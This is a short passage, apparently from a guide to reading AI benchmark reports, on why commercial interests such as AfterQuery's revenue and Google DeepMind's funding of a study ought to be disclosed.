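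The last row of the example report matters because commercial interests are common in this field, as with FrontierCode and SWE-WebDevBench, and can be hard to spot. AfterQuery announces on the App-Bench page that its annualized revenue has passed $100 million, but doesn't say there what it sells or whether any of the ranked companies are customers. Ho and colleagues disclose that Google DeepMind, whose models appear in their data, paid for the study and employs two of its authors. A commercial interest doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but disclosing it helps readers decide which results most need an independent rerun.
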